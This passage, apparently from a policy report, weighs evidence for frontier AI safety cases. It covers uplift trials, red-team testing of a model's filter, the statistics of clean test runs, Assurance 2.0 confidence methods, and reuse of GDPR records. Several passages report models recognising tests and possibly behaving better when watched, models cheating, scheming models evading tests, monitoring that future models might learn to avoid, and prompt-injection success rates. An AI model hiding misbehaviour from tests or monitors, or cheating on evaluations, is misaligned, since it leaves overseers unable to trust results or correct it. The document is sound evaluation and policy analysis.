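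Zhang and colleagues got a much larger effect with models from the same period. In their computer-based study, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that allowed the comparison. The contrast suggests that models in mid-2025 gave novices a lot of knowledge but much less practical skill. A regulator would need to know whether a lack of knowledge or a lack of practical skill was holding attackers back.

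A regulator can reasonably conclude from the laboratory trial that mid-2025 models did not make most novices competent at this work, and that high scores on biology questions had exaggerated the immediate danger. The trial also provides a baseline, since about 7% of novices succeeded with only the internet. But it gives little direct evidence about later models. Participants struggled with DNA assembly partly because the models recommended wrong sequences and materials, and a later model might not make those mistakes. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". Two-fifths of the participants with AI never uploaded an image to get help, and a determined attacker might learn to use the models better.

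To use the trial's null result as evidence about a later model, a developer would have to show that the later model is no better than the tested one at the steps where participants got stuck.

A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), proposes running new trials about every six months and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model. The trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of developing some biology benchmarks. But four new frontier models came out while it was running. The proposal therefore depends on developers being able to strengthen safeguards after release, which they can't do once people have downloaded a model.

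Even a clear increase in laboratory success would not imply an equally large increase in risk. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected a fivefold increase in success in a future trial to imply only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### Adversarial testing of safeguards

A red team that gets past M's chemistry filter proves that the filter has a weakness, but a failed attempt shows only that those people could not find one with the time and methods they had. The reviewer should check how experienced the attackers were, how long they worked, what they knew about the filter and whether they attacked the version that customers will use. The reviewer can then hire someone else to attack the filter.

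Testing a safeguard against too narrow a range of attacks can make it look stronger than it is. In a November 2026 paper, Anthropic argued that tests based on single prompts and refusal rates may not show how models behave in real situations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model might refuse a harmful request at first but answer it after the user has gradually changed the context.

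The reviewer should also compare the results with the failure rate that the safety claim requires. Gray Swan tested models against prompts containing instructions designed to change their behaviour. Fakti.bg reports that these attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against an Nvidia model. M's filter faces a different kind of attack, so neither figure applies to it directly. But M's developer needs a failure rate of about 1 in 80,000 attempts, far below even the 2.3% rate, which is about 1 in 43.

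### Model internals, company records and incidents

A model's internal activity can reveal things that its answers and written reasoning do not. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company found signs of unspoken suspicion that the model was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. Researchers can also suppress the internal activity associated with recognising a test and run the test again. If the model then behaves worse, its original score was probably too good.

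Evidence from a model's internal activity can't yet show that the model has no dangerous tendency, because researchers may have missed the activity that would reveal it. Outsiders usually can't repeat the work without access to the model's internals. A reviewer can at least ask how often the method was right on examples where researchers already knew the answer.

Records of how a developer trained a model can help a reviewer decide whether older evidence still applies. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement on an earlier model partly because OpenAI had made no risk-critical changes to its architecture, its training incentives or what it could do in its environment. Such records don't establish that the resulting model is safe. The reviewer should check them against the original training logs, since a developer's summary can leave out inconvenient details.

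Incidents can reveal harm or misbehaviour that tests may not have predicted. After disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". One incident can disprove a claim that something never happens, but a lack of incidents is much weaker evidence for the claim, because few people may have used the model in the relevant way, or the developer may have missed the failures.

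The incidents that OpenAI disclosed about GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassured METR, because they suggested that the company's monitoring could catch serious misbehaviour. METR said it might worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A reviewer can find out how much the monitoring misses by staging simulated incidents and counting how many it catches. Business Standard reports that OpenAI has tested its own monitoring this way.

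### What a test record must contain

Buhl and colleagues say that developers should explain in detail how they produced each piece of evidence, what the results were and how someone verified them. Their sketch of a safety case includes the evaluation script, which is the code that runs the test.

| Item | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact model, and which safeguards were on | A result for M with its filter does not apply to M without it |
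| Prompts | The full wording of every instruction | METR believes that wording can affect how often a model cheats |
| Tools | Software, internet access and any other aids | A model may fail only because it lacked a tool that attackers have |
| Budget | Attempts, time and computing power for each task | A 5% chance of success becomes 64% over 20 attempts |
| Scoring | The rules for success, partial success and cheating | The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours |
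| Exclusions | Every run or participant left out, and why | Leaving people out can change the conclusion |

The laboratory trial shows how excluding participants can change a result. AI did not significantly improve success at growing cells among all 153 participants, but it did among the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Hong and colleagues reported both results and had registered their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group, so readers could see that they had not picked the more convenient answer.

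The developer should also keep the full transcripts, which a reviewer needs to look for cheating, and a working copy of the model it tested, which anyone would need to run the test again.

### Grading two pieces of evidence for the same claim

A reviewer can grade evidence on four qualities. Independence depends on who ran the study, who paid for it and who could have suppressed the result. Relevance depends on how closely the study's people, tasks and setting match those in the claim. Freshness depends on how much the model, the tools and attackers' methods have changed since the study. Repeatability depends on whether another team could follow the record and get a similar result.

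Suppose a developer plans to release a new model, N, at the end of 2026. The developer claims that a novice using N is at most twice as likely to complete the laboratory steps for making a virus as a novice using only the internet. It cites the trial by Hong and colleagues and a trial of its own, in which ten novices attempted the same tasks, five with N and five without, and none succeeded.

| Quality | Trial by Hong and colleagues | Developer's own trial |
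|---|---|---|
| Independence | Good: outside researchers ran it, and the funders they consulted had no authority over the design | Poor: the developer ran it and profits from the release |
| Relevance | Fair: novices did real laboratory work, but did not have to obtain their own materials | Fair, for the same reasons |
| Freshness | Poor: participants used models from mid-2025 | Good: participants used N |
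| Repeatability | Good: the researchers registered their plans and described the tasks in detail | Poor: the developer kept only a summary |

The developer's trial tested the right model, but it was too small to establish the claim. Even if N tripled the 6.6% success rate of Hong and colleagues' internet group, there would be about a one-in-three chance that all five people using N would fail. The larger trial doesn't establish the claim either, even for the older models, because its results are compatible with a 2.6-fold increase.

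Citing both trials together does not solve the problem, because each had too few successes to rule out a doubling. The developer should either run a larger trial of N, with outside assessors and a full record, or drop this claim and base its argument on its safeguards.

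## Calculating how much the evidence proves

Suppose a red team attacks M's chemistry filter 3,000 times and the filter stops every attempt. The developer's claim about M holds only if the filter fails on at most about 1 attempt in 80,000. The red team's 3,000 attempts are far too few to prove that, as a short calculation shows.

### What a clean run of tests proves

Let p be the chance that the filter fails on any one attempt. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the chance of n clean attempts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

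(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, more than 95% of such test runs would include at least one failure. Statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. The probability that this claim is true also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test, so it need not be 95%.

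If none of 3,000 test attempts succeeds, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, 100,000 real attempts by customers would produce about 100 successes.

To support a claim that the filter fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, the developer needs about 30,000 attempts without a failure. A single failure doesn't disprove the claim, but the equation must then include the chance of exactly one failure, which raises the multiplier from 3 to about 4.74. The developer would then need about 47,000 attempts in total, with no second failure.

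| Failure rate to rule out | Attempts needed with no failures | Attempts needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 80,000 (the limit for M's filter) | 240,000 | 380,000 |

If the developer repairs the filter after a failure, it has a new filter and should start counting again. It also can't run several batches of tests and report only the clean one.

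### When the calculation misleads

Red-team attempts are rarely independent. A team might devise 100 methods of attack and try each in 30 wordings. If the filter detects a method, it will probably block all 30 versions, so the 3,000 attempts may provide little more evidence than 100 would. If all 30 versions of each method always gave the same result, the upper limit on the filter's failure rate would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 100.

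The calculation also treats every attempt as a random draw from the same pool, but real attackers study why one attempt failed before making the next. Once they find a method that works, they can reuse it and share it. A filter that stops all but 1 in 100,000 of the red team's prompts might therefore stop almost none of the attackers' prompts.

The test may also differ from real use. Lee and colleagues contrast AI with traditional engineering, where the same inputs produce the same outputs and engineers understand how each component behaves. An AI model's behaviour can change with the wording of a prompt or the context around it. Suppose 1% of real attempts are in a language that the red team never tried, and the filter misses half of those. The filter will then fail on at least 1 in 200 real attempts, however many English attempts it blocked in testing.

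The developer would do better to add new methods, languages and attackers, because running more tests of the same kind solves none of these problems.

### Failure rates too low to test

Decades ago, aircraft engineers reached the limits of what testing could prove. A common target for flight-control systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing that a system meets this target would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand.

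Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical testing could not establish failure rates this low. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if all you know about a system is that it has run for a certain time without failing, you should give it only about an even chance of running that long again without failing.

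AI developers can test faster than aircraft engineers. A program could send M 240,000 prompts fairly cheaply, but skilled people could not write that many, and automated prompts may not imitate a determined attacker well. The developer cannot realistically test the top-level claim directly, because showing from a clean record alone that the yearly chance of a deadly chemical attack is below 1 in 20,000 would take 60,000 years.

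### Adding other evidence with Bayes' theorem

The developer may have reasons to trust the filter before testing it, such as its design or the record of an earlier version. Bayes' theorem is a rule for combining such prior beliefs with new results.

Suppose reviewers start out 90% confident that the filter fails once in 10,000 attempts, and think the only alternative is that it fails once in 1,000. The better filter would get through 3,000 attempts without a failure 74% of the time, and the worse one only 5% of the time. After a clean run, the reviewers should be:

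(0.9 × 0.74) ÷ (0.9 × 0.74 + 0.1 × 0.05) ≈ 99%

confident that they have the better filter. They reached this figure with a tenth of the 30,000 attempts that the 3/n rule requires, because their prior beliefs did much of the work. If the alternative were a filter that fails once in 5,000 attempts, it would survive the test 55% of the time, and the same clean run would raise their confidence only from 90% to 92%.

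A reviewer should therefore ask how much the evidence changed the estimate, as well as how high the estimate is. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give an example with invented figures. The starting assumptions imply 98.5% confidence that a program is correct, and passing its tests raises this to 99.5%. The tests are weak evidence because the method of judging the results is unreliable, so a faulty program would pass a third of the time. M's developer could have the same problem if it used a second AI model to identify M's dangerous answers and that model often missed them.

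### From confidence in the parts to confidence in the whole

The claim about M depends on several statements all being true, including these four: the developer has considered every important method of attack, the filter fails rarely enough, no more than 200 customers will try, and no more than 1 in 1,000 of those who get help will succeed. Suppose reviewers are 95% confident in each of the four.

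If reviewers are 95% confident in each of four statements and the statements are independent, their confidence that all four are true is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 81%. Without assuming independence, they can add up the doubts to find the lowest possible confidence. Four doubts of 5% make 20%, so confidence could be as low as 80%, which happens if no two of the statements can be false at the same time. With 20 such statements, multiplying gives about 36%, and adding up the doubts gives a minimum of zero.

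Confidence can also rise when two pieces of evidence support the same claim, but a shared weakness can make the combined figure badly wrong. Suppose M has one filter for requests and another for answers, and each misses 1 in 300 attempts. If they fail independently, both will miss only 1 in 90,000, which is just inside the permitted rate. But if the developer trained both filters on ordinary text, and 1 in 1,000 attempts uses a code that neither can read, both will miss at least 1 in 1,000, which is 80 times the permitted rate. The first calculation assumed that attackers would use ordinary text, but no reviewer checked this because nobody had written it down.

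Butler and Finelli found the same flaw in proposals to make software safer by having separate teams write several versions. Engineers could not assume that the versions would fail independently, and proving that they did would take as much testing as the engineers had hoped to avoid.

Bloomfield and Rushby treat the independence of two pieces of evidence as a separate claim. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an automated analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two methods are independent, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. If reviewers are only 90% sure that the methods are different enough, the combined confidence falls to 89.5%. That figure is probably too low, since testing alone gave 95%, but it shows how strongly the combined confidence depends on independence.

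Doubt about an argument also affects the risk estimate itself. Bloomfield (2024) gives a formula for this, developed for nuclear control systems:

expected failure rate = c × claimed rate + (1 − c) × worst rate

Here c is confidence in the claimed rate, and the worst rate is the highest plausible one if the claim is wrong. Suppose reviewers are 95% confident that M's filter fails once in 80,000 attempts, but think it could fail as often as once in 100 if they are mistaken. The expected rate is then about 1 in 2,000, roughly 40 times the claimed rate. Almost all of that rate comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong, so the developer would gain more by strengthening the argument than by proving a lower failure rate.

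### Assurance 2.0 and the search for defeaters

Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI, developed Assurance 2.0, a method in which reviewers may estimate probabilities only after examining the argument. Reviewers first check whether each claim follows from the claims and evidence below it. They then look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt the argument, and either answer each one or accept it as a residual doubt whose risk is negligible. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls the goal "indefeasible" confidence, which means that the argument has been examined so thoroughly that no credible new information would change the decision.

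A defeater can target an argument's claim, its evidence, or the link between them. If the claim is that M's filter works, a reviewer might contradict it by producing a prompt that gets past the filter. The reviewer might instead weaken the evidence by showing that the red team recorded its results carelessly. Or the reviewer might accept the results but point out that the team attacked an older version of the filter, so those results don't support the claim about this one.

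Developers are poorly placed to find all these doubts because they want the argument to succeed. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends that company staff outside the safety-case team challenge the argument, and that people outside the company then do the same. It cites an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. One reviewer attributed the discovery partly to not having set out to confirm that the system was safe.

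Some engineers measure confidence by counting defeaters, which are doubts about the safety case. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 9|10 means that the developer has resolved nine of ten doubts. The notation does not specify how much each resolved doubt should add to confidence. A developer that finds three doubts and resolves them all gets a perfect score, while one that finds 50 and resolves 45 does not, even though it has probably looked harder. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) ties confidence to the severity of the doubts as well as their number.

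### A trial on a frontier AI argument

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to the weakest branch of the 2024 cyber template, which relies on the developer to notice novel attacks and withdraw the model. They filled in the missing argument with three claims: the developer will detect a novel attack within one day, revise its safety case within five more days, and take the model offline within one more. Together, these claims would limit the time between a novel attack and the model's withdrawal to seven days.

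This small part of the argument has seven elements, including the assumptions that connect the claims and evidence. Barrett and colleagues gave them illustrative probabilities. Multiplying these gave 22% confidence in the seven-day limit, while adding up the doubts left zero confidence. To reach 95%, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in every element. That is hard to justify for a prediction that executives will switch off a profitable model within a day, and a complete safety case has many more elements.

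Bloomfield and Rushby have since stopped recommending these two calculations for general use. Both give very low figures for any long argument, even when the developer has added steps to make it more thorough. Their new method uses a different formula depending on how the claims relate. In one of their examples, three claims held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence can give anywhere from 55% to 99.7% confidence in the conclusion. For the seven-day limit, however, they found multiplying was exactly right, because each step depends on the one before. The 22% was therefore a fair result for the probabilities used, although those probabilities were invented.

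Barrett and colleagues also tried to improve on invented probabilities by using a Delphi panel, in which experts each give an estimate, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. The researchers had no human experts available, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini in roles such as economist and policy analyst. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel's probabilities matched actual outcomes better than the human forecasts did. The panel then estimated a 67% chance that developers' reluctance to shut down a model would prove a valid objection, and a 19% chance that scheming models would evade the tests.

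When the researchers repeated the process ten times, the estimates typically varied by only four to seven percentage points. The method is therefore repeatable, but 50 copies of one small model are likely to share the same mistakes. Barrett and colleagues suggest combining AI and human experts.

One paper concluded that building numerical estimates improves a safety case, but that nobody should trust the final percentage as an absolute measure. It also cites interviews with 19 safety practitioners about numerical methods, in which 13 had a negative opinion of the methods and only one had a positive opinion.

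### Can a bad argument get a good score?

The most detailed criticism of numerical confidence is *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), by NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway. They examined 12 methods. The inventors had usually offered a single example with a plausible answer as evidence that their method worked. Graydon and Holloway changed the inputs in those examples to extreme values where they could, and checked whether the answers still made sense.

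Bloomfield and Rushby recount an example in which a system is safe if its engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list. Lowering confidence that the list was complete from 99.9% to 0.01% reduced confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. A developer could have missed nearly every hazard and still received a respectable score. Methods that average the sub-claims have a similar fault, because the average can stay high when 19 claims are strong and one is almost certainly false.

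Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers using Assurance 2.0 would reject both arguments before calculating anything, since they could not accept a claim with almost no support. Their own formula also multiplies the score by confidence in the list, so a score of 90% would fall to about 0.01%. Their reply answers the extreme cases but helps little when reviewers wrongly believe a claim, because they would judge it sound and give it a high probability.

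Graydon and Holloway also wanted controlled experiments or historical studies showing that a method's scores can be trusted before regulators use those scores to approve critical systems. Bloomfield and Rushby support their method with theory and worked examples, which do not meet this requirement.

Avoiding numbers is also risky. Bloomfield and Rushby note that officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. But they also acknowledge that before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on misleadingly low risk figures while engineers worried about how the shuttle's seals would behave in the cold. M's developer could reasonably use confidence estimates to decide whether to pay for more red-teaming or for better intelligence about attackers, but it should not offer them to a regulator as proof that the filter is good enough.

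## Reusing data-protection evidence, and where it fails

A company that trains and sells a large AI model already has to prove a good deal under data-protection law. M's developer would probably have records of the personal data it uses, a written assessment of the risks to the people concerned, security audits, and tests of whether M reveals its training data. If this evidence also supported M's safety case, the developer could save months of work. Many of the methods can be reused to support a claim about attacks using M, but few of the results can, because someone can use M to attack a power station without involving anyone's personal data.

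### How data-protection law makes companies prove things

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept in similar form after leaving the EU, covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data is the **controller**. Under the accountability principle in Article 5(2), the controller must follow the law's principles, such as fairness and security, and be able to demonstrate that it does. Article 24 also requires the controller to choose measures that suit the risk and review them when necessary.

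Three more duties produce much of the paperwork:

- Under Article 30, the controller keeps a record of its purposes, the kinds of people and data involved, and who receives the data. The regulator can ask to see it.
- Under Article 35, the controller writes a data protection impact assessment before it starts any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. It describes the processing, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks and sets out measures against them.
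- Under Article 36, the controller must consult the regulator before starting if the risk would stay high despite those measures. The regulator has eight weeks to give advice, or 14 in complex cases, and can forbid the processing.

The frontier AI rules in the EU, California and New York have no equivalent of this last step before a release. But this step depends on the controller's own first judgement of how high the risk is, so a company that underestimates the risk never has to consult anyone.

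### Who has to prove that security was good enough

On 15 July 2019, Bulgarian media reported that somebody had broken into the computers of the country's National Revenue Agency. Personal data on millions of people had appeared online, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Cybercrime* (2023). Many of those people sued the agency because they feared that criminals would misuse their data. A Bulgarian court asked the EU Court what each side had to prove, and it answered in December 2023 in case C-340/21.

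*A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024) explains that the breach alone did not show that the agency's security was inappropriate. But the agency had the burden of proving that its security was appropriate. A law report by ICLR adds that judges must examine what the measures were, how the agency applied them and what effect they had in practice. The Court also held that an expert's report is not always necessary or always sufficient.

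A court or regulator could judge M's chemistry filter in the same way. Neither one successful jailbreak nor a policy document describing the filter would be enough to prove whether it is adequate.

The ruling is less helpful on who must provide the proof. *The GDPR as a cyber risk management system* (Porcedda, 2024) discusses the law as a way of managing cyber risk, which it is for organisations that hold personal data. If a criminal used M to break into a tax agency, the agency would have to defend its security. But the GDPR would not normally require M's developer to prove anything about the help M gave, because the developer did not control the stolen data.

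### What a developer must show to call a model anonymous

A model can memorise parts of its training data, including personal data. If nobody can realistically get that data out, the model is anonymous and the GDPR doesn't apply to the model itself, so developers have a strong reason to claim anonymity. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national regulators. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains how they should test this claim.

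The developer must show that two things are very unlikely: that someone could extract personal data from the model directly, and that someone could obtain it by asking the model questions, whether or not they meant to. Both likelihoods must be "insignificant" for every person whose data the developer used in training. The EDPB does not put a number on "insignificant". In outline, the developer would have to:

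1. **Check what the model is for.** A model that imitates a particular person's voice after training on recordings of it can't be anonymous.
2. **Consider who might try to get data out.** The developer must allow for every means that someone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time, the technology and any other information they have. A public model needs tougher testing than one that only employees can reach.
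3. **Record the design choices.** These include which sources the developer used or excluded, how it filtered out personal data, and whether it used methods such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the model.
4. **Check that engineers followed the design**, for example through code reviews and audits.
5. **Attack the model.** Testers try to find out whether a particular record was in the training data (membership inference), get the model to repeat training text (regurgitation), and rebuild training data from the model (inversion and reconstruction).
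6. **Keep the evidence.** The file should say who ran each test, when, how and how thoroughly, with the results. It should also contain any impact assessment, or the reasons for not writing one.

The EDPB allows other approaches that protect people equally well, and warns that ticking every item is not conclusive. It also says that passing a test against known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. If the regulator can't confirm that the measures worked, it may conclude that the developer has broken the accountability principle.

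Filters on the model's answers cannot stop someone who has a copy of the model, so they offer limited support for an anonymity claim. Such a claim is therefore closer to an inability argument than to a safeguard argument.

The words "for every person" make the claim very hard to prove by testing. Suppose M's training data mentions 10 million people. Testers pick 3,000 of them at random, try to extract information about each, and get nothing. By the 3/n rule, up to 1 in 1,000 people, or 10,000 in total, could still be exposed. The developer would also need evidence about how it filtered the data and trained the model.

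Developers' actual files may fall well short of this. In October 2026 the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, reported on a two-year programme of supervising foundation model developers. It found that many did not sufficiently understand whether their training data contained personal data and had limited evidence that their safeguards worked, according to the National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have since made or promised improvements. The ICO also conceded that current training methods make it technically difficult to comply with the law.

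The British test for whether a model contains personal data resembles the European one. Hunton's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Challenges in AI* reports that the ICO asks whether someone could use the model to single out a person, link records about them or extract their data.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

EU governments want to change some of these rules and agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). As of late November, the GDPR had not changed, because negotiations couldn't begin until the European Parliament adopted its own position (Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe*, 2026).

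The most disputed question is what counts as personal data. The European Commission proposed changing the definition, and in February the EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to refuse. (The EDPS supervises the EU's own institutions.) EU governments kept the definition but added an Article 25a on data in which codes replace names. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the same data could be personal for the company that holds the key but not for an independent recipient with no reasonable way to identify anyone. Critics quoted in The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* think this would narrow the definition in practice, since companies would largely decide for themselves whether data is personal. A developer that trained on coded records from a supplier might then argue that it needed no impact assessment.

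The critics also object to a new Article 88bis, which, as they read it, would presume that a company has a legitimate interest in using personal data for AI. At present, the company has to identify the interest and show that it needs the data and that people's rights don't outweigh its interest.

Companies would have to report a data breach only if it was likely to create a high risk for people, and they would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72, so regulators would probably see fewer incidents. The position also includes common templates and a single EU list of high-risk processing, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Both would make companies' files easier to compare.

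### California's privacy assessments and audits

California's privacy regulations, in force since January 2026, require two kinds of document that a developer might want to reuse. One is a risk assessment, which a business must write before it sells personal information, processes sensitive information or uses automated tools for important decisions about people, such as hiring. In it, the business weighs the benefits of the processing against the risks to consumers' privacy. The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing when the risks outweigh the benefits. Training a general-purpose chatbot does not by itself trigger this requirement, but the developer may need to write an assessment for another reason.

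From April 2028, an executive must submit summary information about the assessment and attest under penalty of perjury that the business carried it out. The business doesn't normally submit the full report, but must supply it within 30 days if the state demands it.

Businesses that handle large amounts of personal information must also have a yearly cybersecurity audit. The largest must finish their first by April 2028. The auditor can be an employee but must be independent, and can't base the findings mainly on what managers say. The auditor examines areas such as passwords, encryption, access controls and how the business responds to incidents.

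This audit could support a claim that thieves are unlikely to steal M, if it covers the computers that store M. The regulations only require it to cover the protection of personal information, so the developer should check that those computers are included. Even a perfect audit would not show what M could help a customer do to other people's systems, because it only assesses how well the company protects its own.

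### Two claims about the same model

Suppose the developer makes two claims about M. The privacy claim is that nobody can extract personal data from M. The attack claim is that M gives attackers no serious help, for example in shutting down the pumps that supply a city's water. The computers that control the pumps hold no personal data. (A real safety case would state both claims more precisely.)

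| | Privacy claim | Attack claim |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty to assess | Use of personal data | The model's training compute or capabilities |
| Who could be harmed | People in the training data | Anyone who depends on the target |
| What testers look for | Output that matches training data | Attacks that people can carry out only with M's help |
| Who holds the evidence | Mostly the developer | The developer, intelligence agencies and the operators of likely targets |
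| Worst outcome of one failure | Serious harm to the people whose data leaks | Many deaths at once |
| Effect of publishing details | People learn how the company uses their data | Attackers may learn what works |
| Who can seek a remedy | A person whose data the company misused | Often nobody, until an attack happens |

The most basic problem is what triggers an impact assessment under the GDPR. A developer could train a model entirely on software and engineering manuals with every name removed, and produce a capable hacking tool that needs no such assessment. The EDPB's opinion applies only to models trained on personal data. The developer will still need an assessment if it handles its customers' data in risky ways, but that assessment covers the effects on those customers.

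The unit of harm matters for the same reason that HSE sets separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once. The limit for M's chemical risk is a 1-in-20,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 50 people. A risk at that limit raises each British resident's yearly risk of death by only about 1 in 28 billion, so an assessor who considered one resident at a time would have no reason to act.

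The usual methods for scoring privacy risks make this worse. The ICO's guidance on impact assessments includes a sample grid in which serious harm counts as low risk if the chance of it is remote. A developer that rated the attack on the pumps this way would not have to consult the regulator. The grid works reasonably well for choosing between ordinary privacy measures, where most harms are limited, but it understates the risk of unlikely disasters.

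When testers try to extract data from M, they can also check their results against the training data. They have nothing to check against for an attack that nobody has carried out, so they need the capability tests and trials with people that a safety case uses. The developer can search its own training data, but it doesn't know how many groups want to attack a water company, or how well the operators would defend its pumps.

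Openness is usually good for privacy, since people need to know how a company uses their data before they can object. But a full account of how testers got M to disable a pump would show others how to do it. The developer can publish the conclusion and give the details to a regulator in confidence, but the public then has to trust the regulator to check them. Privacy testers have a milder version of this problem, because publishing a method for extracting data can also help thieves.

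To get a remedy under the GDPR, someone must be able to say that the company broke the law in handling data and that this harmed them. The threshold for harm can be low. In the Bulgarian case, the Court of Justice of the EU accepted that fear of misuse can itself be damage. But if M made an attack on a city's water slightly more likely, the residents can't claim compensation for that under the GDPR. After an attack, they would need to rely on other liability rules.

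### What carries over to a safety case

The burden of proof carries over most directly from data protection to safety cases. Under both, a company can't defend itself by saying that nobody has proved it wrong. A developer used to the GDPR's accountability principle will already have staff who know how to document a decision for a sceptical regulator.

Dated records also transfer well. A reviewer can use the privacy file to find out which data went into M, who approved each change and which safeguards were running on a given day. The procedures for assessing risk before use and consulting the regulator when the risk stays high transfer well too. A legislature could copy Article 36 for dangerous capabilities and require a developer that can't reduce a risk enough to go to the regulator before release. The legislature would have to replace the article's trigger and find a regulator with the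 right expertise.

A few of the results are useful too. The ICO warns that training data may include passwords and API keys, which are codes that give one program access to another. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports the ICO's concern that someone could extract these and use them to break into systems. A good result on an extraction test therefore supports one small part of the attack claim, that M won't output a working password from its training data, but it doesn't show that M can't break into a system another way.

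The two files can also conflict. A safety reviewer wants full transcripts of tests and of suspicious conversations. Transcripts of real conversations often contain personal data, and the GDPR forbids companies from keeping it longer than they need it. The developer should decide in advance which transcripts the safety case depends on, write down why it needs them, and restrict who can read them. Otherwise it may delete its best evidence to comply with the GDPR.

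### Would a wider impact assessment solve the problem?

Some legal scholars have argued for years that impact assessments should cover more than individual privacy. In *AI and Big Data* (2018), Alessandro Mantelero proposed assessing human rights, ethical and social effects, partly because data use can harm whole groups. Nathalie Smuha's *Beyond the Individual* (2021) went further and distinguished harm to individuals and groups from harm to society. For example, manipulating voters can damage democracy even though no single voter may be able to show a serious loss. Using environmental law as a model, she suggested mandatory impact assessments with public comment, independent monitoring, and rights that people could use without proving personal harm.

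Article 35 of the GDPR gives this view some support, because it refers to risks to "the rights and freedoms of natural persons", which could include the right to life. But the risk has to come from processing personal data. A wide reading would therefore make the developer consider more kinds of harm from M's use of personal data, but it wouldn't cover an attack on the pumps that uses no personal data.

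Smuha's approach handles the attack on the pumps better, because it doesn't need personal data or an individual victim. The assessor would have to consider the loss of a city's water as a harm to society. The assessor would still need to know how much M would help an attacker, which is harder to establish and can't be learned from public comment. Public participation would also be difficult when the most important evidence has to stay secret.

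The EU has already adopted one broader assessment. Article 27 of the AI Act requires some organizations to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk systems. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They then notify a regulator of the results. If a data protection impact assessment already covers some of this, they can build on it.

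This assessment can be required even when no personal data is involved, but it would still miss the attack on the pumps. The duty to carry it out falls on organisations that use a high-risk system. M's developer doesn't take on that duty merely by selling a general-purpose model, and the attackers won't carry out an assessment. Even a water company that ran its own pumps with AI would be exempt, because Article 27 excludes systems for critical infrastructure.

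Wider assessments are probably most valuable for harms such as discrimination, where affected people can describe what happened to them and the details are safe to discuss. For attacks, Article 55 already requires providers of the most capable models in the EU to assess systemic risk, whether or not personal data is involved. The developer would gain more from doing that assessment well than from adding a chapter on cyberattacks to its privacy file.

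### The UK regulator and the hacking incidents of 2026

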